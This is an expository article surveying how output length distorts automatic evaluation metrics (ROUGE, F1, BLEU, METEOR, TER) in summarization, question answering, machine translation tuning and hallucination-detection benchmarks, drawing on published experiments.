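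A length limit doesn't make a summary readable either. ROUGE-1 counts matching words in any order, so a system could in principle fill its 665 bytes with likely words that form no sentences. NIST had assessors rate the writing separately. One of their seven questions was how much useless, confusing or repetitive text they would remove to make the summary more concise. Padding could lower the rating on this question, but it did not directly affect coverage or ROUGE.

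### One system, three scores

Length limits make scores comparable only if everyone applies the same one, and even a shared byte limit allows different numbers of words. A limit of 665 bytes holds about 111 words if they average five letters plus a space, and about 121 if they average four and a half letters. A system that uses shorter words therefore has about ten more chances to match the reference.

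Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014), in *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, noted that this variation noticeably affects ROUGE, especially recall. They also found that researchers were reporting very different scores for the same system. CLASSY 04 was the best official entry in DUC 2004, and three later papers that used it as a point of comparison gave its ROUGE-1 recall as 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%.

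Hong's group attributed the differences to the settings used for ROUGE. For length, researchers could leave a summary as it was or cut it to 100 words or 665 bytes. Settings unrelated to length determined whether ROUGE counted function words such as "the" and "of", and whether it reduced words to their stems, so that "killed" matches "kill". Papers also differed in n-gram size and in whether they reported recall, precision or F1, but these choices can't explain the gap here because all three figures are for ROUGE-1 recall.

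Hong and colleagues did not say which settings produced each figure. They scored CLASSY 04 at 37.62% with a 100-word limit, stemming the words and keeping function words, so cutting the summaries to 100 words can't by itself account for a score as low as 30.8%. Removing function words is a more likely cause, because these words match easily. Different length limits could plausibly explain the smaller gap between 39.1% and 38.3%.

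When Hong's group scored 12 systems with identical settings, ROUGE-1 recall ranged from 35.30% to 39.79%, a spread of about 4.5 points. The published scores for CLASSY 04 alone differed by 8.3 points. A new system with a recall of 37% would have appeared to beat CLASSY 04 by 6 points or lose to it by 2, depending on which paper its developers used for comparison.

### A length allowance for answers

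NIST faced the same problem with recall at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), another of its yearly evaluations, when it began to test systems on questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?". Systems answered with lists of text fragments of any length. Assessors listed the facts a response could contain, marked some as vital, and checked which ones each system found. Recall was the share of the vital facts that appeared in the response.

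Precision was harder to measure because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response. Voorhees used length as a rough substitute, and credited the idea to the evaluation of summarization systems. Each response got an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every listed fact it contained, vital or not. A response within its allowance had a precision of 1. For longer ones, the formula was:

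precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

Precision simplifies to allowance / length, so a response twice as long as its allowance scores 0.5. The final score combined precision and recall with the same weighted F formula that Lin used for ROUGE-L. A trial run used β = 5, which Voorhees called arbitrary.

In Voorhees's example, a response to the question about Reeve contained two of the three vital facts and one other listed fact. Its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters, well above its actual length. The following scores are calculated from the formula, on the assumption that the system pads this response without adding any listed facts:

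| Length of response | Precision | Score with β = 5 | Score with β = 3 | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 characters | 1 | 0.675 | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| 600 characters | 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| 1,200 characters | 0.25 | 0.627 | 0.571 | 0.364 |
| 4,000 characters | 0.075 | 0.511 | 0.373 | 0.135 |

With β = 5, the response keeps about three quarters of its score at more than 13 times its allowance. If its 4,000 characters also included the third vital fact, it would score 0.743, more than the concise version. With β = 3 it would score only 0.526, less than the concise version.

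BBN tested this weakness at TREC 2003, which also used β = 5. *TREC2003 QA at BBN* (Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel, 2003) describes a simple baseline that copied sentences mentioning the subject of the question from the retrieved documents. It skipped sentences that mostly repeated earlier words and stopped once the response exceeded 4,000 characters. BBN chose this high cutoff because the score favored recall. The baseline scored 0.49, higher than every other group's system, while BBN's own far more elaborate systems scored between 0.520 and 0.555.

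Xu and colleagues suggested that either the technology was still immature or the long responses had "fooled" a score that put too much weight on recall. Their results fit the second explanation but don't rule out the first. Perfect precision on every question would have raised their best system's average only from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (2004) reported scores with the same allowance but with β = 3.

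Some of the advantage of longer responses may have been deserved. In the trial run, assessors gave each response an overall rating before anyone counted facts. They preferred two of the more verbose systems, which averaged 936 and 1,121 characters, and least liked the two tersest, which averaged 85 and 34. The score with β = 5 also put these systems at the top and bottom. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system that averaged 165 characters rose from fourth place to first, although the assessors had not preferred it. Length alone was not enough, however, since the system with the longest responses came only sixth of eight with β = 5.

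### What a limit leaves open

TREC allows longer responses when they contain more facts, but a person has to identify those facts. ROUGE only counts word matches, and a length limit was a simple way to make its scores comparable without further human work.

Evaluators still have to choose the limit, and the resulting scores can't show whether they chose the right one. NIST's reasoning in 2004 was sound for an application with exactly 665 bytes to fill. If a reader would rather have 300 bytes, a system that conveys everything important in that space gets no credit for being shorter, and may score lower than one that fills the remaining 365 bytes with minor details.

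Fixed limits also don't allow a fair comparison of systems that set their own summary length. If one writes 60 words and another 100, truncating both at 60 removes text that the second system's users would have read. Leaving both untruncated restores the advantage that recall gives to longer output. Researchers mostly used F1 to compare such systems, but Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) found in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length* that F1 was not ideal either.

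## Did replacing recall with F1 remove the effect of length?

F1 still depends on length, although a system can no longer raise its score indefinitely by writing more, because extra words lower precision. Adding text to a summary raises F1 if enough of the new words match the reference, even if they match less often than the words already there.

For news summaries of up to about 100 words, longer output often scored higher. When references are only a word or two long, longer output scores lower, and F1 can mark a correct answer as wrong because it is a full sentence.

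### How F1 replaced fixed lengths

Sun and colleagues found that seven of the most cited summarization papers from before 2015 all compared systems at equal lengths. They date the move away from this practice to *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015), which trained a neural network on about 4 million news articles to turn an article's first sentence into a headline. The paper's formal definition of the task still assumes that the system is given the output length in advance. Later neural systems mostly determined their own output length.

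Soon afterward, Chopra, Auli and Rush (2016), in *Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Attentive Recurrent Neural Networks*, scored headlines with F1 instead of recall, calling F1 "more balanced". Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) argued for F1 more fully in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*. They objected that length limits differ between datasets, which makes results hard to compare, and that recall without a limit unfairly favors longer summaries. They thought F1 solved the problem because it can penalize longer summaries without a length limit.

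Both groups kept recall with a 75-byte limit for the DUC 2004 data, and Nallapati's group adapted their output to it. Without a forced length, their models wrote headlines of about 8 words, close to the average reference. For DUC, the group blocked the end-of-summary marker so that every summary ran to exactly 30 words. Only about 12 or 13 words fit in 75 bytes, so the summaries filled the limit and the scorer ignored the rest.

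*SummaRuNNer* (2016), which describes a system that selects whole sentences, gives another reason for using F1, which is that neural systems that write their own sentences can learn when to stop. SummaRuNNer always selected three sentences, which gave it high recall but reduced its precision. The paper suggests that adjusting the length to each article might raise F1 further. According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the neural summarization literature adopted F1 without further discussion.

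### When does added text raise F1?

Let *M* be the number of matching words, *c* the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. Precision is M/c and recall is M/r. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives:

F1 = 2M / (c + r)

Now add *k* words, of which *m* match. The new score is 2(M + m) / (c + r + k), which is higher than the old one if:

m/k > M / (c + r) = F1 / 2

Added text therefore raises F1 whenever its match rate is more than half the current F1.

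In the earlier example, 20 of Summary A's 40 words matched the 50-word reference, giving an F1 of 0.444. Added words raise that score only if they match at a rate above half of it, 0.222. In Summary B, 8 of the 40 added words matched, a rate of 0.20, so B's F1 was slightly lower. If 10 had matched, the rate would have been 0.25 and F1 would have risen to 60/130, or 0.462. Half of A's own words match the reference, so the added text can match at half the rate of the original and still improve the score.

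The threshold can also be written as precision × c/(c + r), which shows how it changes with length:

| Output length / reference length | Match rate that added text must exceed, as a share of current precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 200% | 67% |
| 400% | 80% |

Added text needs the least precision to raise F1 when the summary is short. Recall is then lower than precision and pulls the harmonic mean down, so a few new matches can make up for some loss of precision. The precision needed rises as the summary grows but always stays below the summary's current precision. BLEU is stricter because, past the reference length, added text must roughly match the current precision to raise the score.

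F1 prevents the crudest padding, because adding words that match nothing in the reference always lowers F1, though it doesn't always lower BLEU. But text taken from the source article usually contains some matches. If it matched at a constant rate *q*, F1 would equal 2q × c/(c + r), where c and r are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and every added word would raise the score. In practice, the match rate falls as the summary grows, because ROUGE counts each word of the reference only once and the easy matches run out. F1 peaks when the match rate of new text has dropped to half the current score.

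This peak need not be at the reference length. F1 would peak there only if the match rate fell to half of current precision just as the summary became as long as the reference, and the formula does not ensure this.

### Where the peak lies in practice

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of length on CNN/Daily Mail, where the references average about 53 words. They used three simple methods to generate summaries with limits from 50 to 300 words. One copied the opening sentences of the article, another picked sentences at random, and TextRank picked the sentences most similar to the rest of the article. For Pointer-Generator, a neural summarizer that can copy words from the article, they varied the output length up to about 150 words.

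As summaries got longer, recall rose and precision fell for all four methods. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually, even when the sentences were picked at random. No method improved on its best F1 by going past 100 words. Scores based on neural representations of the text, rather than on matching words, also rose with length up to about 100 words.

Sun's group then collected the output of 16 systems, most of them neural. The systems' average summary lengths ranged from 43 to 85 words, all on the rising part of the curve. Over this range, the F1 of random selection rose from 0.245 to 0.296, or about 5 points on the 100-point scale, from length alone. That is ten times the average gap that Grusky found between the five leading systems on the same data.

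The threshold explains this gain. If we treat the averages as one typical summary with a 53-word reference, the extra 42 words added about 9 matches, or roughly 0.21 per word. That is above the threshold at 43 words, which was about 0.12.

Better systems may gain less from length. TextRank's F1 rose by 1.8 points when its summaries grew from 50 to 71 words, while random selection gained 2.9 points over the same range. The 5 points therefore measure how much length can matter, and it would be wrong to subtract them from the score of every long summary.

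For headlines, the peak was even further from the reference length. In *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020) copied the first words of each source sentence and varied how many they took. The references averaged 8 words, so researchers commonly used the first 8 words as a baseline. F1 peaked at about 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points higher than this baseline. The systems they wanted to compare produced average lengths of 9 to 15 words, a range in which copying more words raised the score. They recommended reporting average output length and comparing only systems with similar output lengths.

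### Comparing each system with random selection

Grouping systems into length brackets provides no way to compare systems in different brackets. Sun and colleagues wanted one score for all systems, and considered several ways to correct F1.

They considered a penalty like BLEU's for summaries shorter or longer than the reference, but rejected it because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length. That assumption is more reasonable for translations than for summaries. The CNN/Daily Mail references, for example, are simply the highlights that the news sites published, whatever their length. Dividing F1 by the number of words would not work either, since F1 doesn't rise in proportion to length.

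They instead divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentence selection at the same average length:

normalized score = F1 of the system / F1 of random selection at the same length

A score of 1.4 means that the system did 40% better than chance. They averaged ten random runs to reduce noise and interpolated between the measured lengths.

The correction changed the order of the systems considerably. The following are seven of the 16, with ranks out of 16:

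| System | Average words | F1 | Random F1 | Normalized score | Rank by F1 | Rank after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up neural system | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 | 1 | 2 |
| Neural sentence selection | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 | 3 | 6 |
| The same, with sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 | 14 | 3 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 | 4 | 11 |
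| Pointer-Generator, trained to avoid repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 | 5 | 5 |
| TextRank, longer | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 | 12 | 15 |
| TextRank, shorter | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 | 15 | 13 |

Many neural summarization systems scored below a baseline that used the first three sentences of an article as the summary. This baseline also produced the longest summaries in the comparison. After normalization for length, it fell from 4th place to 11th, behind the Pointer-Generator version that it had beaten by 0.9 points. Some of the negative results in this literature may therefore have come from systems that were better at choosing content but scored lower because their summaries were shorter.

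Compression shows the largest change. Shortening the selected sentences cut the summaries almost in half and lowered F1 from 0.409 to 0.362, but it raised the normalized score from 1.384 to 1.473.

Other results held after the correction. The bottom-up system had the highest F1 with 30 fewer words than the baseline of the first three sentences, so length can't explain its lead. A variant of the same system ranked first after normalization. The neural sentence selector also still outscored the baseline at nearly the same length.

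### Does the correction favor short summaries?

Sun and colleagues acknowledged that a short summary can beat random selection by a large margin more easily than a long one. The formula for F1 shows why. Both systems have the same *c* and *r*, so these cancel out and leave the ratio of their matches:

normalized score = M of the system / M of random selection

This ratio is the same for precision and recall, so it no longer matters which of the three metrics is used. (For averages over many articles, this is only approximate.) Added text raises the ratio only if it beats random text by a larger factor than the existing summary does. If a system scores 1.4, adding a sentence that matches 1.2 times as often as a random one lowers its score.

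A sensible system picks the most important sentences first, so its advantage over chance tends to shrink as it adds more. If the system and the random baseline both return the whole article, the normalized score is exactly 1. Someone who wanted only to raise this score could therefore return just the one sentence most likely to match.

TextRank shows both the benefit and the drawback of normalization. Both versions rank sentences the same way, but the shorter one gets the higher normalized score. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the longer version's extra 21 words matched about as often as random text would have. These words raised the F1 score, and normalization removed that gain. But random sentences from the right article can still be useful to a reader, and whether 71 words serve that reader better than 50 depends on how much they want to know.

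The tilt toward short summaries did not dominate the results for these 16 systems. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.500 for F1 to 0.205 after normalization, so systems with longer summaries still scored slightly higher on average. A plain neural baseline with 48-word summaries came last on both measures. Sun's group also tried a version of random selection that cut off the last sentence to reach an exact length. With that version, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.115), and the compressing system stayed third. However, none of these systems had been developed to raise the normalized score, and developers who targeted it would have had a reason to shorten their output.

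### An earlier warning from sentence compression

Researchers working on shortening single sentences encountered this problem before neural summarizers existed. In 2011, Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch argued in *Evaluating sentence compression* that many published comparisons were invalid because the systems had deleted different amounts of text. They defined the compression rate as the length of the shortened sentence divided by the length of the original, so a higher rate means longer output.

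They ran a leading system on 250 sentences at several compression rates and asked people to rate the results from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how much of the meaning remained. Both ratings fell steadily as the sentences got shorter. To check that this was not a fault of the system, they also shortened 50 sentences by hand. People could often tighten a sentence without much harm, but the ratings dropped sharply below about 40% of the original length. Changing the compression rate by only 5 percentage points could change a rating by as much as 0.1.

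Napoles and colleagues then repeated a published comparison between a system by Clarke and Lapata and an older one by McDonald:

| | Compression rate | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published: Clarke and Lapata | 78.4% | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| Published: McDonald | 68.5% | 3.50 | 3.17 |
| Repeated: Clarke and Lapata | 64.1% | 3.83 | 3.66 |
| Repeated: McDonald | 64.2% | 3.94 | 3.87 |

At equal rates, McDonald's system scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The repetition therefore shows only that the published advantage may have come from longer output, not that McDonald's system was better. Ratings from the two studies can't be compared directly, because their judges' ratings of the same McDonald sentences differed by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

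The raters may have been right to prefer the longer output, since a sentence that keeps more of the original usually preserves more of its meaning. The mistake was to credit the method for a difference that came from how much text it deleted. Even a quality measure with no bias toward length would have led to the same mistake.

Napoles and colleagues proposed that one system is better than another if it scores higher at the same compression rate, or if its output is shorter and scores at least as well. This rule needs no correction formula and doesn't assume an ideal length, but with F1 as the score, it ranks only about a third of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 systems that Sun's group tested. It ranks the bottom-up system above the first three sentences, which are longer and score lower. It can't rank those sentences against the Pointer-Generator version, because the longer summary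 has the higher F1.

### Short references and wordy answers

Researchers still use ROUGE F1 to check whether a language model has answered a factual question correctly. The references are often a single word or name, and the effect of length is reversed. Once an answer contains every word in the reference, each additional word lowers F1 because it can't match anything.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Testing a detector requires labels for which answers are wrong, and many researchers label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L F1 is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.3. In one example, the question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model answered with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. Its F1 is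 2/(12 + 1), or 0.154, so it is labeled a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of more than five words scores below 0.3.

On a set of real Google queries, Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 7.8% of the questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to an LLM judge. The prompt asked for brief answers, but the model often wrote longer ones. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the two figures were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%.

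ROUGE also made answer length look like an excellent hallucination detector. The study measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a wrong answer higher than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without the example answers, the length of Mistral's output alone reached 0.934 under the ROUGE labels, higher than any of the six detectors in the study, but only 0.634 under the judge's labels. That is still better than guessing, which suggests that wrong answers did tend to be longer, but most of length's apparent advantage came from how ROUGE labeled the answers.

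The comparison relies on the judge being more accurate than ROUGE. Human annotators agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE on 200 answers, but the researchers had selected answers on which the two methods disagreed. This sample shows which method is more accurate when they disagree, and it exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains how such labels can bias comparisons between detectors. Some detectors estimate a model's uncertainty by multiplying the probabilities of all the words in its answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers look more uncertain. If ROUGE F1 also tends to mark longer answers as wrong, the detector's estimates match the labels for a reason unrelated to truth, and its score rises. Errors unrelated to length would make the comparison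 less precise but would not systematically favor one detector.

They tested seven ways of labeling answers against human judgments of 450 answers. Two methods that use language models to judge correctness agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which did better than the F1 version. With a short reference, recall only measures whether the expected answer appears, so putting that answer in a full sentence doesn't lower the score. But a model could exploit this by listing several possible answers, since the wrong ones wouldn't lower its score either.

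## What happened to output length when systems were trained to raise these scores?

Output length usually moved toward whatever length the metric scored highest. When developers tuned translation systems on BLEU over a whole set of sentences, the output had about as many words as the references. Tuning on other metrics, or on a version of BLEU for single sentences, often made the output too long or too short.

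A tuning program tries many settings and keeps those with the highest score, so it will pick up any advantage the metric gives to longer or shorter output, whether or not its developers know about that advantage or intend to exploit it.

### How developers tuned translation systems

The statistical translation systems of the 2000s produced many candidate translations of a sentence and ranked them by a weighted sum of scores. One score came from a translation model, which estimated how likely two phrases were to be translations of each other. Another came from a language model, which estimated how natural the output was. A third, the word penalty, depended only on the number of words, so changing its weight made translations longer or shorter overall. Tuning a system meant choosing these weights.

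The standard method was minimum error rate training (MERT), introduced in Och's *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003). MERT alternates between two steps. First, the system translates a tuning set with its current weights and keeps a list of the best candidates for each sentence, often 100 or 1,000. MERT then searches for weights that would rank better candidates first, as measured by a metric such as BLEU over the whole tuning set.

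In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) explain why training a system to raise a metric's score needs a special search. The metric changes only when a different candidate reaches the top of a list, so there is no gradient to follow. But if the weights move in a straight line, each candidate's score changes linearly, so the program can calculate where one candidate overtakes another and check the metric only at those points.

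### One tuning method, three metrics

He and Way (2009), in *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training*, used MERT with several metrics and compared the length of the resulting translations with the references:

| Metric used for tuning | Chinese–English | French–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 102% | 100% | 99% |
| METEOR | 121% | 109% | 96% |
| TER | 77% | 93% | 89% |

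TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference and divides them by the reference length. In He and Way's example, the reference is "The house is small". The output "The house" needs two insertions and scores 0.5, while "That is a small house" needs three edits and scores 0.75, which is worse. TER has no separate length penalty. A missing word, a wrong word and an extra word each count as one edit, so a system gains little by attempting a difficult phrase.

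METEOR gives more weight to recall. Leaving aside its penalty for scattered matches, it combines precision and recall like this:

F = precision × recall / (α × precision + (1 − α) × recall)

With *M* matching words, output length *c* and reference length *r*, this simplifies to M / (α × r + (1 − α) × c). Added words therefore raise the score if their match rate is above (1 − α) × F. With α = 0.5, the formula is F1, and the threshold is half the current score, as before. Cer and colleagues used the standard English setting, α = 0.8, which lowers the threshold to a fifth of the score. A version fitted to human rankings used α = 0.95, which lowers it to a twentieth.

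He and Way attributed part of the verbosity of METEOR-tuned output to the metric's penalty for scattered matches, which was weaker for English than for French. When they used the French setting for English, the Chinese–English output shrank from 121% to 113% of the reference length. Combining metrics also shortened the output, to 109% when they tuned on the sum of BLEU and METEOR and to 96% when they also included TER.

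Cer's group asked people to compare translations from systems tuned on different metrics, using 200 sentences per language pair. For Arabic–English, people preferred the system tuned on BLEU to the one tuned on METEOR with α = 0.95 in 62% of cases. The recall weight does not clearly explain this result, because setting α to 0.5 in the same version of METEOR won only 54% of comparisons with the original, which was not a significant difference. For Chinese–English, people preferred BLEU tuning to tuning on TERp, an extension of TER, in 57.5% of cases. Earlier studies had found that TERp agreed better with human judgments, so a metric that ranks existing systems well can still be a poor target for tuning. As an extreme case, Cer and colleagues expected tuning on BLEU without its brevity penalty to produce "pathologically short translations".

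### Why did PRO translate too briefly?

MERT works with a handful of weights but not with thousands. Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), from 2011, can handle many more because it treats tuning as classification. For each source sentence, PRO draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates and discards those whose scores differ by 0.05 or less. It keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences and trains a classifier to pick the better candidate in each. The system then uses the classifier's weights as its own.

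PRO therefore needs a score for every candidate sentence, and ordinary BLEU is unsuitable because it is zero for any sentence without a matching four-word sequence. PRO uses BLEU+1, which adds one to both the matches and the total for each n-gram length:

smoothed precision = (matching n-grams + 1) / (n-grams in the output + 1)

Users noticed that PRO's translations were too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced much of the problem to BLEU+1's smoothing. The extra matching n-gram it adds implies an extra word in the reference too, but BLEU+1 still computes the brevity penalty from the original reference length. The smoothing raises precision without changing the penalty, so the penalty counts for relatively less.

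A small example calculated from the formulas shows the effect. Suppose a five-word candidate matches two words of a five-word reference but no two-word sequence. Its BLEU+1 score is 0.302. Deleting one of the unmatched words raises the score to 0.310, even though the candidate is now too short. If the brevity penalty also assumes one more reference word, the same deletion lowers the score from 0.247 to 0.241.

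Nakov's group also suspected that scoring sentences separately made the output too short. Corpus-level BLEU lets a system move words between sentences, which Chiang and colleagues had criticized, but this freedom also helps keep the total length right. When a program scores each sentence separately, this favors translations slightly shorter than their references, and the small shortfalls add up.

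They tested several remedies on Arabic–English data. One dataset came from NIST and had four references per sentence. The other consisted of TED talks with one reference, and they also ran this experiment with the tuning and test sets swapped. The table gives the length ratio on the tuning set, followed by BLEU on the test set:

| Version of PRO | NIST | TED talks | TED talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
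| Original | 0.981 / 48.45 | 0.958 / 26.34 | 0.952 / 26.45 |
| No smoothing | 0.987 / 48.58 | 0.970 / 26.46 | 0.953 / 26.49 |
| Brevity penalty smoothed too | 0.988 / 48.65 | 0.987 / 26.38 | 0.991 / 27.10 |
| The same, with "grounding" | 0.992 / 48.79 | 0.996 / 26.33 | 1.003 / 27.07 |
| Reference length rescaled | 0.984 / 48.50 | 0.975 / 26.39 | 0.972 / 26.75 |
| Bonus for longer output | 0.992 / 48.81 | 1.024 / 25.63 | 1.033 / 26.40 |
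| Corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 / 48.59 | 1.000 / 26.20 | 1.000 / 26.74 |

Smoothing gives a candidate with no matches a precision score above zero, and grounding subtracts that score. Rescaling adjusts the reference lengths according to how far off the total length was in the previous round. The bonus comes from letting the brevity penalty rise above 1 when the output is longer than the reference. For the corpus-level version, PRO scored each candidate together with match counts from other sentences.

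Smoothing the penalty as well as the precision brought the length much closer to the target and raised BLEU by 0.65 points on the swapped TED data. The bonus helped on the NIST data, but it made the TED translations too long and lowered their score. Nakov and colleagues advised trying several remedies for each dataset and choosing the one whose length ratio on the tuning set was closest to 1.

To find out whether the score or the tuning method was responsible, they also used BLEU+1 in MIRA, another tuning method. MIRA normally scores a sentence together with the match counts of recent ones, and its length ratios on the three tuning sets were 1.006, 1.002 and 0.998. With BLEU+1, they fell to 0.986, 0.983 and 0.974. This drop and the perfect ratios that PRO reached on corpus-level BLEU are strong evidence that the score caused most of the problem. Since MIRA's output with BLEU+1 was still longer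 than PRO's, part of the bias probably came from PRO itself.

PRO had succeeded in raising the score it was trained on, sentence-level BLEU. On the NIST tuning set, its short translations averaged 46.20, compared with 45.83 for the corpus-level version. The group measured improvement only with BLEU, so the results show that the remedies recovered lost BLEU points, but not that readers would have preferred the longer translations.

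### Candidates five times too long

The same researchers also tried tuning on longer sentences, which should reduce the problem if smoothing matters most in short ones. They got the opposite failure, described in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (2013). When they tuned PRO on the longer half of their Arabic–English tuning set, test BLEU was 44.57, compared with 47.53 for MERT and 47.80 for MIRA.

The "monsters" of the title are extremely long candidates that served as the worse example in a pair:

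| Round of tuning | Better candidates (words) | Worse candidates (words) | References (words) | BLEU+1 of worse candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 53.2 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 53.4 | 2.19 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 52.5 | 2.81 |

In the first round, the better candidates were slightly longer on average, so PRO learned to favor longer output too strongly. Some of the new candidates were then far too long and scored very low. PRO keeps the pairs with the largest score differences, and a good translation paired with one of these "monsters" has a larger difference than almost any other pair. PRO also keeps candidates from all earlier rounds, so the monsters stayed in the pool. The classifier learned little about what separates a good translation from a slightly worse one, and the weights fluctuated from round to round.

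This time the tuning method caused the problem. MIRA still reached 47.59 when it used BLEU+1, while PRO fell to 21.35 when it used MIRA's score. Smoothing the brevity penalty and grounding the precision, the earlier remedy, raised PRO only to 45.71.

Nakov and colleagues got better results by rejecting any pair whose two candidates differed in length by more than 10 words. This raised BLEU to 47.99 and made repeated runs more consistent. On the full tuning set, where monsters did not dominate, the limit did not change the average score. Accepting pairs at random also removed the monsters, but it lowered BLEU slightly on the full set because many of the pairs were too similar for the classifier to learn much from them. The group recommended the length limit as the default.

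### Learning how wordy the translator was

A tuning program gets all its information about length from the tuning set. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) studied what MERT and PRO learn from it in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*. They defined verbosity as the number of words in the reference divided by the number in the source sentence. Verbosity depends on both the languages and the translator's style.

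The researchers split four tuning sets for each language pair into short, medium and long sentences, tuned a system on each part, and used it to translate the same sentences. With MERT, the verbosity of the output correlated with that of the references at 0.98. With PRO, even in a version protected against monsters, the correlation was only 0.44, and the ratio of output to reference length depended on the length of the source sentences. PRO's translations were slightly too short after tuning on short sentences and increasingly long after tuning on longer ones. The researchers attributed this to the smoothing, because adding one to a small count changes it proportionally more.

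After MERT, the verbosity of a system's output on unseen test sets still correlated with the verbosity of the tuning set at 0.95 to 0.98. In effect, MERT trains the system to produce a fixed number of words per source word. This is a disadvantage if the reference translations in the test set are terser or wordier than those in the tuning set.

For PRO, the choice of tuning sentences could matter as much as a real improvement to the system. These are Arabic–English results with a single reference:

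| Tuning data for PRO | Length ratio on the test set | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest half | 0.894 | 27.44 |
| Longest half | 0.969 | 29.51 |
| Random half | 0.941 | 28.96 |
| Full set | 0.934 | 28.88 |
| Full set, with smoothed penalty and grounding | 0.979 | 29.68 |

The longest half contains about four times as many words as the shortest half, so PRO also had more text to learn from. But the longest half did better than the full set, which contains all the same sentences and more, so length is the likelier explanation. Guzmán and colleagues recommended tuning PRO on texts with wordy references to offset PRO's tendency to produce translations that are too short.

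A length ratio of 1 means only that the output is as long as these particular references. BLEU treats the references' length as correct, and MERT reproduces it, even where it reflects only the translator's preference.

### The right length and the wrong words

Controlling length doesn't stop the rest of the text from getting worse. In *BLEU Is Not the Colour*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann started with a statistical system's German–English translations and changed them at random, keeping only changes that raised BLEU against the reference. They switched off all the system's other scores, including the language model. After a million steps for each of 52 documents, average BLEU rose from 19.4 to 47.8, but many of the translations became nonsense.

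One sentence matched its reference word for word, except that the word "cancers" came after the full stop. The program worked by replacing, moving and swapping phrases, and a leftover word lowers BLEU least at the end of a sentence. The experiment is more extreme than tuning because the program had access to the reference for every sentence it changed. A tuned system can adjust only general weights, and it still has a language model to keep the output fluent. Smith and colleagues left open whether ordinary tuning could cause similar damage.

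### Summarizers trained on ROUGE

Neural summarizers gave developers more direct control, because reinforcement learning can adjust all of a model's parameters to raise a score. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had their model write two summaries of each article, one by sampling words at random from its predictions and one by always choosing the likeliest word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE score, training made it more probable, and otherwise less so. They compared this with ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of the reference, and with a mixture of both. Human raters scored the results on CNN/Daily Mail from 1 to 10:

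| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest score and the least readable summaries. Its most common fault was a series of short, broken-off sentences toward the end. These fragments might have persisted because added text can raise F1 without forming a sentence, but the experiment did not separate length from other effects. Adding next-word prediction to the training lowered the score by 1.3 ROUGE points and raised readability above its level before ROUGE training.

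F1 doesn't keep a summary within a particular length, so developers who need a limit have to build it into the training. *Global Optimization under Length Constraint for Neural Text Summarization* (Makino, Iwakura and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty for summaries that exceed the desired length to a training objective based on ROUGE. On CNN/Daily Mail, 6.7% of the resulting summaries were too long, compared with roughly 20% to 50% for other training methods. A penalty during training lets the model learn to finish within the limit, so less of the summary is lost than with DUC's truncation.

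### Short output can also come from the search

A system's output can be too short even if its training never involved BLEU or ROUGE. Neural translation systems usually search for the output with the highest probability, and each additional word lowers that probability. A more thorough search may therefore find shorter translations that have a higher probability but leave out part of the source. Developers often correct for this by dividing the log probability by the output length or by adding a bonus for each word.

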